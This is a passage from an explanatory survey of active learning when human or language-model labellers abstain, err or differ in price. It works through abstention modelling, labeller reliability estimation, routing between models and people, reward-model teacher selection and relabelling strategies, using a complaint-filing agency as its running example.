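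The software must also learn the labeller's general willingness to answer. If the agency queried only equally uncertain complaints and the labeller answered 40% of them, the labeller might be willing but the complaints hard, or reluctant but the complaints easy. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan therefore subtract the part of q that a change in the labeller's general habits could explain equally well. The remainder is the information about the classifier, and it is sometimes zero. Separating the two explanations requires queries at different levels of uncertainty, which is another reason to include some random complaints in every batch.

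Finally, they weight this information by how much it would improve the class boundary, because some parameters have little effect on which class an item gets. In simulations with one feature and two classes, labellers answered 40% of queries overall but only 16% of those at the boundary. The table gives the average error above that of the best possible classifier, in percentage points.

| Selection method | 300 queries | 900 queries |
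|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.093 | 0.033 |
| Entropy | 0.197 | 0.063 |
| Discounted score only | 0.066 | 0.018 |
| Discounted score plus response term | 0.058 | 0.017 |

Entropy sampling did about half as well as random sampling, because it kept querying near the boundary and received answers to only about 20% of its queries. The two methods that accounted for the response probability queried further from the boundary and received answers to about 40%.

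Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan also ran the full method with only the response term removed from the scores. The term produced a statistically significant gain in just one of the nine combinations of labeller and budget, the one with 900 queries and a moderate link between uncertainty and abstention. There it cut the excess error by 23%, or about 0.01 percentage points. Most of the benefit in these simulations therefore comes from avoiding regions where the labeller tends to abstain, and comparatively little comes from using the abstentions as information.

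#### A replay of real abstentions

Their other test is unusually close to the agency's situation. It used 2,999 complaints about financial products, in six classes. Totakura and colleagues had shown each complaint to ten crowd workers. Individual workers' response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%. Overall, the workers responded 97% of the time to the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a classifier and 83% of the time to the hardest tenth.

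The replay treated each worker as a separate labeller and kept the worker's real abstentions, but replaced every label the worker gave with the correct class. Each run began with 300 random queries. The table shows the percentage of test complaints that the classifier misfiled after further queries.

| Selection method | 150 more | 300 more | 450 more | 600 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.0 | 25.4 | 25.0 | 24.7 |
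| Entropy | 24.6 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 23.5 |
| Discounted score only | 25.8 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Full method with response term | 25.8 | 24.3 | 23.5 | 23.1 |

Entropy sampling had the lowest error at the two smaller budgets, and the full method had the lowest at the two larger ones. At those larger budgets, the full method's advantage over the discounted score was statistically significant but came to about one complaint in 900. Its lead over entropy sampling after 600 queries was not significant once Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan allowed for the number of comparisons. Its improvement over the discounted score was significant for only one of the ten workers individually. The full method and the discounted score also calculated information differently, so the response term may not explain even the small gap between them.

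A version that ignored abstentions when choosing queries had the same error as the discounted score, to the nearest tenth of a point, at all four budgets. That makes sense when labellers answer over 80% of queries even on the hardest complaints. The workers' own labels were right only about 79% of the time, so in a real campaign wrong answers would probably be a bigger problem for the agency than missing ones. Discounting matters most when some kinds of complaint get almost no answers, as the scanned letters do.

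### Silence that has nothing to do with difficulty

Learning from abstentions requires knowing why labellers abstain. Suppose labellers in a hurry skip long complaints, and people who lost more money write longer ones. Labellers might then answer 90% of queries at position 0.25 in the ranking, 80% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.75. If the true threshold is at 0.2, the three-point algorithm will receive more answers at 0.25 than at 0.5 and wrongly infer that the threshold is closer to 0.5 than to 0.25. Unless the labels first give enough evidence of where the threshold lies, the algorithm will permanently discard the lowest quarter of the ranking, which contains the threshold.

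A response model can account for causes of skipping that the agency records. In the replay, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan included the length of each complaint so that the model would not attribute every skipped long complaint to difficulty. The agency could add the time of day and how many complaints the labeller had already read, to account for tiredness. Discounting is safer here than learning from missing answers, because it only needs to predict whether people will answer, not why.

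Other refusals follow a rule. If staff may not read complaints from children, the response probability for those complaints is zero, and so are both terms of the formula. Every method in this section would correctly avoid asking about them. But the classifier would still have to file these complaints and might do so badly, as with the silent side of the U-shaped dataset, so the agency needs someone with permission to label a few.

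Refusals are hardest to handle when they depend on the answer itself. Labellers who have to fill in an extra form for every fraud case may skip complaints because they recognise them as fraud. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume that refusal does not depend on the label once the item's recorded features are taken into account, and Robinson and colleagues leave this case aside. The agency cannot detect such refusals from the complaint text and the pattern of responses, because the labels needed to check are missing. It could have a supervisor label 50 randomly chosen skipped complaints and compare them with similar complaints that labellers answered. It could also replace the single "I don't know" button with separate ones for missing text, unclear instructions and lack of time.

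Pay can also make abstentions more informative. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) observe that workers who earn a fixed amount per answer have a reason to guess. Under their payment rule, the employer hides questions with known answers among the others and calculates a bonus from those questions alone. The employer also chooses a confidence threshold T. Each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, each skipped question leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero.

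With T at 80%, a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1.25. If a worker is 90% confident, answering multiplies the bonus by an expected 0.9 × 1.25, or about 1.13, so the worker should answer. At 60% confidence, the expected factor is 0.75, so the worker should skip. The expected factor is always the worker's confidence divided by T, which exceeds 1 only when the confidence is above T. Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule gives workers this incentive while also paying the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted check question wrong. In preliminary experiments with over 900 combinations of worker and task on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, error rates often fell by half or more, at the same cost or less.

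The rule discourages guessing, but it does not stop workers from rushing. If a perfect score on five check questions earns a bonus of $10 and T is 80%, a worker who skips everything still receives $3.28. Using ten check questions would reduce that to $1.07, but the agency would have to use more queries on complaints whose labels it already knows. The calculation also assumes that workers care only about their average earnings. Losing the whole bonus over one mistake may make cautious people skip complaints that they could have labelled correctly, and the software would then treat those complaints as difficult.

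## Estimating labellers' reliability and choosing whom to ask

The agency could send a complaint to a senior investigator, temporary staff or a language model. They differ in price and accuracy, so the agency has to measure how often each is right before choosing among them.

### Test items with known answers

The most direct way to measure reliability is to mix in test complaints whose class the agency already knows, like the hidden check questions in Shah and Zhou's payment rule. Labellers sort these along with the rest, and the agency counts how many each person gets right. If someone gets 15 out of 20 right, the 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 53% to 89%. With 75 out of 100, it runs from about 66% to 83%, and with 300 out of 400, from about 71% to 79%. Reliably telling a labeller who is right 85% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time takes about 250 test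 complaints for each.

If the agency has ten labellers, testing each on 100 items would use its whole budget of 1,000 answers. Testing each on 20 items would use 200. That is too few to rank the competent labellers but enough to catch somebody who is guessing, since a random guess among six classes is right 17% of the time.

The test items also need to be as hard as the real queries. In the first section's example, labellers misfiled 5% of plain complaints and 35% of borderline ones. They would score 92% on random test items, but only 71% on a batch chosen by uncertainty sampling in which 80% of the complaints were borderline.

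*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* accounts for the difficulty of each item by fitting a logistic regression to the test answers. The regression predicts the chance of a mistake from the labeller's overall accuracy and the classifier's uncertainty about the item. On a collection of music clips, the average accuracy of 44 crowd workers was estimated at 73.1% from 589 test answers, compared with a true figure of 73.3%. But that is only about 13 answers per worker, so the estimate for any one worker could still be wrong by 20 points or more.

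### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If labellers make their mistakes independently, the agency can estimate their accuracy without knowing any right answers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each mark the same 20 complaints as urgent or not urgent. All three agree on ten, Ana alone differs on two, Ben alone on three and Cleo alone on five. Ana and Ben therefore give the same label 15 times, Ana and Cleo 13 times, and Ben and Cleo 12 times.

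Two labellers who are right with probabilities p and q agree with probability a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The left side is 0.5 for Ana and Ben, 0.3 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.2 for Ben and Cleo. For Ana, (2p − 1)² is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75, so her accuracy is about 93%. The same calculation gives 79% for Ben and 67% for Cleo.

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 gets the same figures in a way that extends to more labellers, more classes and missing answers. It estimates the true labels and the labellers' accuracies in turn:

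1. Take the majority answer as the truth. Ana then matches it on 18 of the 20 complaints (90%), Ben on 17 (85%) and Cleo on 15 (75%).
2. Work out how likely each majority answer is to be right, giving more weight to more accurate labellers. The odds of being right are 9 to 1 for Ana, 5.7 to 1 for Ben and 3 to 1 for Cleo. Where Ana alone differs, the odds in favour of the other two are 5.7 × 3 / 9, or 1.9 to 1, if urgent and non-urgent complaints are equally common.
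3. Recalculate each labeller's accuracy from these probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

| Pattern of answers | Complaints | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 10 | 99% | 99% |
| Ana alone differs | 2 | 65% | 36% |
| Ben alone differs | 3 | 83% | 88% |
| Cleo alone differs | 5 | 94% | 96% |

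By the end, Ana's answer has a 64% chance of being right when the other two labellers disagree with her, even though a majority vote would reject it.

Twenty complaints are far too few to rely on. If Ana had agreed with the others on one of her two exceptions, the method would have put her accuracy at 100% and given Ben's and Cleo's answers no weight. The full method needs even more data because it estimates how often each labeller gives each answer for each true class, which takes 30 numbers per labeller when there are six classes. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* describes a later model that gives each labeller a single reliability, which works better when each person has seen only a small part of the data.

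If Ben and Cleo shared a mistaken rule about urgency, their agreement would make Ana look unreliable, so the agency needs some test items as well. It also has to pay for several answers to the same complaint.

### Learning whom to ask during the campaign

Interval-estimation selection measures labellers' accuracy while they work, so it needs no separate testing phase. In *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling*, Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2009) keep a confidence interval for each labeller's accuracy. They send each query to every labeller whose upper limit is close to the highest one, then take a majority vote. A labeller's upper limit can be high because the labeller is accurate, or because they have answered so few queries that the interval is still wide.

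The open-source library scikit-activeml includes a version that counts an answer as right if it matches the majority, and adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each labeller's record. After 50 complaints, a labeller who has matched the majority on 45 has an upper limit of 97%, while one who has matched it on 30 has an upper limit of 73% and gets no more queries for now. A newcomer with three matches out of five has the same 60% success rate, but keeps getting queries because their upper limit is just over 100% (the formula doesn't cap it). If the newcomer stays at 60%, the limit falls to 77% after 30 answers, and the queries stop.

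On a standard dataset of mushroom descriptions, the method needed less than half as many queries to reach a given accuracy as asking every labeller, and less than a third as many as choosing labellers at random. It depends on the majority being right, so it could rate a careful expert among careless labellers as unreliable.

A labeller who no longer gets queries also cannot show improvement. A follow-up, *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010), tracks each labeller's changing accuracy without needing to know the correct labels. Its method predicted true labels significantly better than taking a majority vote of all labellers.

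### Weighing accuracy against price

The best labeller may not be worth the price. Donmez and Carbonell's proactive learning compares a dependable labeller with a second one who has a single defect. In their three scenarios, the second labeller is reluctant to answer, sometimes wrong, or varies in price. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, give the score that the method uses in each scenario to choose an item and a labeller together:

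| Second labeller | Score for an item and a labeller |
|---|---|
| Reluctant | chance of an answer × value of the item / money spent trying to label it |
| Sometimes wrong | chance of a correct answer × value of the item / price |
| Varying price | value of the item − price |

An item's value is the classifier's uncertainty about it and its close neighbours, so a complaint the classifier is unsure about scores highly if it has many close neighbours in the pool. In the first scenario, each unanswered attempt adds to the money spent, which gradually shifts the choice towards the dependable labeller.

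The software starts with no information about which items a labeller will skip or get wrong, so it uses part of the budget to find out. It groups the pool into clusters and queries the item nearest the centre of each. In Wray and Zilberstein's version, the estimated probability of a response at the centre is 73% if the labeller answered there and 27% if not. Both estimates move towards 50% with distance from the centre. The estimated chance of a correct answer depends on the confidence of a classifier trained on the first labels. This is a weak substitute for test items, since a classifier can be confident about a mistake it has learned.

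Wray and Zilberstein reran the three scenarios on census records and spam emails, with simulated labellers. The dependable labeller cost four times as much as the other. The original methods did better than choosing at random, as Donmez and Carbonell had reported.

The scores are still seriously flawed because each leaves out some of the defects. Wray and Zilberstein showed this with three labellers. One always answered correctly and cost 1. The other two cost 0.01 each. The first of these answered half of its queries, but only 1% of its answers were right. The second answered only 1% of its queries, and half of its answers were right. The first score in the table rates the labeller that is nearly always wrong 50 times as high as the expert, and the second score does the same for the one that rarely answers. The original methods picked these labellers.

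The second score also overvalues guesses. On a yes-or-no question, a labeller who tosses a coin is right half the time, so at a quarter of the price of an expert who is always right, the coin-tosser scores twice as high. Patron and colleagues' limit of 1 − H(ε) bits per answer gives a better comparison because it is zero for a coin-tosser. By that measure, a labeller at a quarter of the expert's price has to be right about 79% of the time to provide as much information per dollar.

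Wray and Zilberstein's own method multiplies the chance of an answer by the chance that it is correct, and plans several queries ahead. It is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions when some facts are hidden. Here the hidden fact is how many of the collected labels are correct. The method matched or beat the originals in all five scenarios tested, including the one with the two nearly useless labellers. However, it uses only whether a labeller responded, so a suspicious label doesn't change the estimate of that labeller's reliability. Planning was also slow, so they handled 40 items at a time.

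### Predicting where a cheap labeller is wrong

People label some items well and others badly, which a single accuracy figure does not show. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, give the example of medical residents, who diagnose common cases correctly but make mistakes on rare ones. The paper's method trains a second classifier, the difference classifier, to predict where the cheap labeller would disagree with the expert. The method sends those items to the expert and the rest to the cheap labeller.

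If the difference classifier wrongly predicts a disagreement, the agency pays for an expert it didn't need. If it misses one, a wrong label goes into the training data. Missed disagreements tend to fall on the same kinds of item, so collecting more data doesn't cancel them out. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore limit missed disagreements to a very low rate and send as few items to the expert as that limit allows.

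They also train the difference classifier only on the contested part of the pool, where the plausible classifiers still predict different labels. This means it can be less accurate. If the target error over the whole pool is 1% and the contested part is 10% of the pool, an error rate of roughly 10% within that part is good enough.

Whether this saves expert labels depends on the error rate η of the best classifier the agency could train. Ignoring constant factors, learning the main task takes (η/ε)² + 1 expert labels, and learning the difference classifier takes η/ε + 1. With η at 10% and a target ε of 1%, these are 101 and 11. If the difference classifier is no more complex than the main one and sends 30% of the contested complaints to the expert, the agency needs about 41% of the expert labels it would otherwise buy. If η is zero, both numbers are 1, and training the difference classifier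 could use more expert labels than it saves.

The method also helps little if the cheap labeller is unreliable throughout the contested part, as people often are near the boundary. It suits a cheap labeller with specific, predictable gaps, such as a temp who files everything correctly except privacy complaints. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove these results but report no experiments, and they assume that the expert always gives the same label to the same item.

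### Matching labellers to items

With more than two labellers, the software can choose items and people together. Chakraborty (2020), in *Asking the Right Questions to the Right Users*, fits a separate error model to each labeller's answers on items with known labels. The method looks for item-labeller pairs with a low value of error probability × price / entropy, while avoiding items that resemble each other. Under this formula, halving the error probability is worth twice the price. The experiments used five ordinary classifiers as labellers, and their mistakes may not resemble human ones.

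*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* proposes a simpler rule, called OLAS, for teams in which each item gets only one label and each person can label a limited number of items. The paper assumes that errors become more likely as the classifier's uncertainty rises and less likely as the labeller's accuracy rises. Under that assumption, the worst error risk is provably lowest when the most uncertain items go to the most accurate labeller, the next most uncertain to the second most accurate, and so on.

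OLAS also excludes any pairing of a labeller and an item whose estimated error risk is above a cap. In one of the paper's simulations, the risk is the item's entropy (on a scale from 0 to 1) multiplied by the labeller's error rate, and the cap is 0.2. A labeller who is right 95% of the time can take any item, one who is right 75% of the time can take items with an entropy of up to 0.8, and one who is right 60% of the time can take items with an entropy of up to 0.5.

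On five standard datasets, OLAS had the best score or came within 0.002 of it. On one small heart disease dataset, its F1 score was 0.778 (1 is perfect), and no other method scored above 0.404. These results are much less impressive than they look, because the simulation made a label wrong whenever the error risk reached 0.2, which was also OLAS's cap, so OLAS avoided practically every wrong label. The paper acknowledges this overlap.

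The other tests are closer to real labelling. In one, 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had sorted 700 music clips into ten genres.

| How items and workers were chosen | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Random items, random workers | 0.650 |
| Uncertain items, random workers | 0.671 |
| Random items, matched workers | 0.677 |
| Uncertain items, matched workers | 0.690 |
| OLAS (matched workers and an error cap) | 0.682 |

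Matching workers to items added about 0.02 to 0.03, and the cap added nothing. Even this test only partly involved people, because workers had labelled only 9.6% of the possible worker-clip pairs. The fitted error model filled in the rest, so it generated most of the labels that the methods received.

The last test used simulated technicians to label Ford warranty claims, which real technicians sort into 36 classes in their spare time. OLAS scored 0.103, compared with 0.094 when items and labellers were chosen at random, and its lead over the two closest methods was not statistically significant. All the scores were so low that the comparison is little help in choosing a method.

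Under matching, people whom the software rates as less accurate get only easy items. They never have a chance to show that they can handle hard ones, so a low early rating may last the whole campaign. The paper suggests reserving a small part of the budget for items outside each person's usual range. The agency has another reason to do this, because a labeller who sees only easy complaints will soon look more accurate than they are.

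### Choosing between a person and a language model

The cheap labeller is now often a language model. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty score to divide items between two models and a person. It accepts a fast model's answer when the score is below a lower threshold, sends items between the lower and upper thresholds to a slower model that reasons step by step, and sends items above the upper threshold to a person.

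To set the thresholds, people label a random sample, and the software estimates the error rate for each pair of thresholds. It adds a safety margin to each estimate and picks the cheapest pair that stays below the permitted error. The agency could use its 200 pilot complaints for this. To be 95% confident of an error rate below 5%, it could accept thresholds that gave errors on 3% of the sample, because the margin raises that estimate to just under 5%, but not thresholds that gave errors on 4%, which the margin raises to 6.3%.

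On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the method cut costs by 78.5% compared with having experts label everything, and kept errors below 5%. Both models were versions of Qwen3-4B, which is small by current standards, so a stronger model could probably take over more of the work.

The guarantee counts every human label as correct. That is reasonable for mathematics but doubtful for complaints, since the complaints that are hard for the model, and so go to people, are often hard for people too. If 20% of complaints go to people who misfile 35% of them, the calculation leaves out seven percentage points of error. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so a model with 5% error overall could still get most fraud cases wrong. The agency would need to check rare classes separately.

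*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) makes the same three-way choice for labelling tasks in online shopping. It too treats human review as the truth, while noting that reviewers disagree, especially about subjective rules. It recommends recalibrating or retraining the router for every new pair of models. New models arrive every few months, so a long campaign would have to repeat this.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues that experts can best improve the instructions language models follow by working on difficult cases, identified by disagreement between models, and that their knowledge should be collected in a form the models can use. Having experts edit or check the instructions directly may not be the best use of their time. People will also disagree about some of these cases because they have no clear answer, but an expert can still help by deciding on a rule.

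The agency also needs to find out whether the model's labels add anything to the human ones. A suitable design is the one in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which fixes the number of human labels (for instance, 300 for a collection of 2,974 online comments) and compares estimates from those labels alone with estimates that also use a language model's probabilities.

### Choosing among teachers for a reward model

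People who compare a language model's answers also differ in expertise and price, but most systems that train reward models treat all their choices as one person's. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023) that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known projects that made this assumption.

They give each teacher a price and a reliability coefficient β, as in Ghosal and colleagues' choice model. In one example, the software recommends conferences to a reader who values papers on applications at 8, benchmarks at 5 and theory at 1. It can ask three professors which kind of paper is better, but only one answers reliably, and the other two answer at random or nearly so.

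The software uses a POMDP to plan ahead, choosing at each step whether to make a recommendation or pay to ask a teacher. This did better than asking all the questions in a fixed period at the start. Choosing which teacher to ask also did better than choosing only when to ask. The experiments deliberately used few possible reward functions so that the software could calculate its uncertainty exactly, but a reward model for a language model is far larger.

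*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) looks only one query ahead and picks the teacher whose answer should improve the reward model most. Both methods draw the comparisons at random, so neither shows how much choosing the question and the teacher together would help.

The most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative. Suppose we know that one answer is better than another, but not whether the difference in reward is 1 or 3. A teacher with β = 50 almost always picks the better answer in both cases, so their choice provides almost no information about the difference. A teacher with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. Each choice provides about 0.07 bits, and repeated choices would gradually reveal the difference. This works only if the choice model is right and β is known.

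Freedman and colleagues also assume that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they express it. When people disagree about what a good answer is, the software will treat those with a minority view as unreliable. It may then query them less often, and the reward model will learn less about what they want.

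## Deciding between a second answer and a new item

The agency can use its next query on an unlabelled complaint or on a second opinion about a labelled one. Relabelling can correct a mistake, while a new complaint gives the classifier another example to learn from.

### How much extra votes improve a label

Suppose labellers mark complaints as urgent or not urgent, and each is right with probability p. A majority of three is right if all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The table gives this probability for several values of p.

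| One labeller | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 56.5% | 60% | 62% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% |

These figures assume that labellers make mistakes independently and are equally likely to be wrong about every complaint. Extra votes improve the label most when labellers are moderately accurate. At 90% accuracy there are few mistakes left to correct, and at 56.5% each vote is not much better than a coin toss. Below 50%, voting makes the label worse. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Minority Reports* that adding two votes to an odd number of votes helps only if each worker is wrong no more than half the time.

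The agency can get the accuracy of a three-vote majority without always paying for three answers. If the first two labellers agree, a third cannot change the result, so the agency needs a third answer only when they disagree. At 75% accuracy, this takes an average of 2.4 answers per complaint.

Voting also helps less when one labeller is much better than the others. A formula in *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives an accuracy of 85% for the majority vote of three people who are right 65%, 75% and 85% of the time, so the agency would do just as well to ask only the best of them.

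Liao and colleagues cut the cost differently, with software that predicts which planned votes would end up in the minority and cancels them before anyone does the work. On two image collections, it removed over 35% of the repeat votes and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The main causes of minority votes were ambiguous images, differences between workers, and tiredness during a shift. However, they counted the original majority as correct in the test, so the results don't show how often that majority was wrong.

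### New items or cleaner labels

If its labellers are right 75% of the time, the agency could use its 1,000 answers to label 1,000 complaints once each and get about 250 wrong, or to label about 420 complaints by majority vote and get about 66 wrong. Neither the larger training set nor the cleaner one is always better.

Sheng and colleagues compared the two options using simulated labellers and descriptions of edible and poisonous mushrooms. When labellers were right 60% of the time and the training set already had 100 mushrooms, collecting more labels for those mushrooms worked better than adding new ones. When labellers were right 80% of the time and the set had only 50 mushrooms, adding new mushrooms worked better, because 50 were too few to train the classifier fully even with perfect labels.

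Relabelling is better value when new items cost money to prepare. Suppose the agency has to transcribe phone calls before anyone can label them, and a transcript costs three times as much as a label. A call with five labels then costs only twice as much as a call with one (eight units instead of four). At this price ratio, with labellers who were right 60% of the time, five labels per item beat single labels on 11 of Sheng and colleagues' 12 datasets and tied on the other.

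Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, found that when items cost nothing to prepare, relabelling helped on only 5 of 12 datasets, even with simulated workers who were right 55% of the time. They trace the difference partly to the type of classifier. A classifier that can only place a single threshold in the ranking of complaints by loss will place it roughly correctly despite many wrong labels, because the errors on either side mostly cancel out, but one that can divide the ranking into hundreds of small pieces will fit a piece around each wrong label. In their simulations, logistic regression did best with single labels, while decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with relabelling.

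The better choice also depends on the size of the budget. With a decision tree and workers who were right 75% of the time, relabelling did better until the budget reached about 60,000 answers, after which single labels did better. With workers who were right 55% of the time, the switch came at about 4,000 answers. Once there are enough examples, the classifier can average out the noise. All these experiments chose new items at random, so they don't cover active learning, which collects more errors near the boundary.

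The newer *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel of people will label emotions in conversations. In one of its three collections, the first extra vote on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.58 nats (a unit of information, like bits) and the second by 0.22. Even so, spreading a fixed budget across all items beat concentrating it on fewer of them in all 15 comparisons, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. The agency has 49,000 more complaints than it can afford to label, so it should probably buy one answer for most of its chosen complaints and a second only where there is a reason to doubt the first.

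### Choosing which labels to check

*Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) shows why uncertainty sampling fails at this choice, even when it can pick labelled complaints as well as new ones. The complaint closest to the classifier's boundary may already have a label. If the software buys another answer for it and the answer agrees with the first, the training labels don't change, so neither do the classifier and its scores. The same complaint is still the most uncertain, so the software buys a third answer, then a fourth. The scanned letters caused a similar loop because queries about them returned no labels, whereas here the loop occurs even though every query returns one.

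The software therefore has to consider how certain the existing answers are, but entropy, the obvious measure, doesn't work either. When Sheng and colleagues relabelled the items whose answers had the highest entropy, meaning the most mixed, the results were worse in the long run than giving every item the same number of answers. If labellers are right 60% of the time, the votes on any complaint will settle near 60 to 40, and their entropy will stay at about 0.97 bits however many the agency buys. But by the formula that Sheng and colleagues used instead, the chance that the majority is wrong falls from 27% after a 6–4 vote to 2% after a 60–40 vote. Under the entropy method, a few items with mixed answers kept receiving more, while those with three matching wrong answers never received another.

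Their best method chose items to relabel by combining the chance that the majority answer was wrong with the classifier's uncertainty about the item. With labellers who were right 60% of the time, accuracy averaged 79.5% over the 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% when every item got the same number of answers. The method only chose among items that already had labels, so it did not address when to label a new item instead.

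Impact sampling, from *Re-Active Learning*, considers both new items and items that already have answers. It retrains the classifier twice for each candidate, once for each possible answer, and counts how many predictions change. Complaints with several matching answers need an adjustment, because one more answer cannot reverse the majority. Suppose a complaint has two "urgent" answers, and changing its label would change 6% of the classifier's predictions. Changing the label would take three "not urgent" answers, so the method divides 6% by three and scores the complaint at 2%.

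Lin and colleagues compared impact sampling with uncertainty sampling that collected one label per item. Impact sampling did significantly better on several simulated problems and on 2,000 sentences that ten crowd workers had each labelled, but its lead was not significant on volunteers' labels for 3,937 galaxies. It was also slow, taking over seven hours to choose 1,000 queries for the sentences. That is about 26 seconds per query, roughly as long as a person would take to answer one.

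### One score for old and new items

ActiveLab avoids the retraining by giving labelled and unlabelled items a score on the same scale. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, define the score as a weighted average of probabilities that the item's current label is right, and the items with the lowest scores get the next answers. An unlabelled item has no current label, so the classifier's best guess takes its place. The average includes:

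- the classifier's probability for the label
- 1/K, where K is the number of classes, which is the probability from a blind guess
- one probability for each answer so far, which is high if the answer matches the label and low if it does not.

The weights depend on how often each labeller agrees with the others and how often the classifier's predictions match the combined labels. A simple example has equal weights, six classes and labellers who are right 80% of the time. An answer that matches the label then contributes 0.8, and any other answer contributes 0.04. In the table, the classifier gives its most likely class a probability of 0.6 and every other class 0.08.

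| Answers so far | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One, which contradicts the classifier | (0.08 + 0.17 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.35 |
| None | (0.6 + 0.17) / 2 | 0.38 |
| Two, one of which matches the classifier | (0.6 + 0.17 + 0.8 + 0.04) / 4 | 0.40 |
| Five, three of which match the classifier | (0.6 + 0.17 + 2.4 + 0.08) / 7 | 0.46 |
| One, which matches the classifier | (0.6 + 0.17 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.52 |

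ActiveLab would first request a second answer for the complaint whose only answer contradicts the classifier, then a first answer for the new complaint. The complaint with five answers comes later, even though its labellers still disagree, because one more answer would add little. The blind guess counts for less as answers accumulate, so the method doesn't keep choosing the same item.

Goh and Mueller simulated labellers with different error rates on a dataset of robot sensor readings. Allowing relabelling was at least as good as always labelling new items at every error rate, and they consider it vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. They suggest that earlier results were less favourable to relabelling because those studies had no good way to choose which items to relabel. But their pool had only 1,500 unlabelled items, so new examples were scarcer than they are for the agency.

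Al Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, set aside a fixed part of the budget for checking labels, 20% in their first experiment. They look for labels that lie close to the decision boundary or differ from those of similar items. In one test on handwritten digits, simulated labellers confused similar pairs such as 1 and 7. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 70% without relabelling, 84% with ActiveLab and 85% with their method, though ActiveLab had been ahead at rounds 25 and 35. When only 10% of labels were wrong, the methods differed very little.

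Al Forhad and Shi send the item back to the same labeller and treat the new answer as independent of the old one. Patron and colleagues noted that the two answers are unlikely to be independent, so the agency should send second queries to a different labeller.

### A test with paid crowd workers

Totakura and colleagues, whose complaints data appeared in the section on abstentions, used real people's answers to compare relabelling with other approaches. They paid workers on the freelancing site Upwork four cents per text to label 3,000 texts from each of three datasets.

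| Dataset | Classes | Workers | Average accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 10 | 74% | 3% |
| Financial complaints | 6 | 10 | 79% | 8% |
| Film plots | 4 | 9 | 56% | 3% |

They then replayed these answers to eight selection methods. Each run started with 500 correctly labelled texts and had ten rounds, with a budget of 100 units each. An answer cost between 1 and 10 units, depending on the worker's rank in accuracy. Four methods chose only the texts and gave them to random workers. Two others, CEAL and Chakraborty's method from the previous section, chose the best worker for each text. The last two were ActiveLab and the incremental method from *Incremental Relabeling for Active Learning with Noisy Crowdsourced Annotations* (Zhao, Sukthankar and Sukthankar, 2011), which keeps asking until one label has more than half the votes and discards the item if that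 hasn't happened after seven.

The next table shows how many texts some of these methods labelled per round, with the number of correct labels in brackets.

| Method | News | Complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts, random workers | 18.7 (13.3) | 18.8 (13.5) | 20.1 (11.4) |
| CEAL (best worker) | 16.4 (7.7) | 10.1 (8.2) | 17.0 (14.0) |
| Chakraborty's method (best worker) | 10.1 (2.9) | 14.2 (4.5) | 27.6 (13.0) |
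| ActiveLab (relabelling) | 18.4 (6.6) | 19.0 (8.0) | 23.3 (10.2) |
| Incremental (relabelling) | 4.3 (3.3) | 4.2 (3.1) | 4.1 (3.0) |

On film plots, the incremental method produced the most accurate classifier with only about four texts per round, three of them correctly labelled. Chakraborty's method used nearly 28 per round, 13 of them correctly labelled, and produced the least accurate classifier. Totakura and colleagues conclude that a small, clean batch can be better than a large, noisy one, particularly when workers are inaccurate.

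Their own figures don't fully support this explanation. CEAL labelled 17 film plots per round and got 14 right. It produced more correct labels than the incremental method, and a higher proportion of its labels were correct, but its classifier was significantly worse. On news, ActiveLab and Chakraborty's method were among the top three, although only 36% and 28% of their labels were correct. Either the choice of texts also mattered, or the new labels had little influence.

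The 500 clean starting labels make the second possibility plausible. Over ten rounds, the incremental method added only about 40 texts to them. Accuracy on news hardly changed during the campaign, but it rose when Totakura and colleagues started ActiveLab with 50 or 100 clean labels instead. With 500 clean labels at the start, a method can rank first by harming accuracy the least. The agency will start with a few dozen labels, some of them wrong, so it has more to gain from labelling new complaints.

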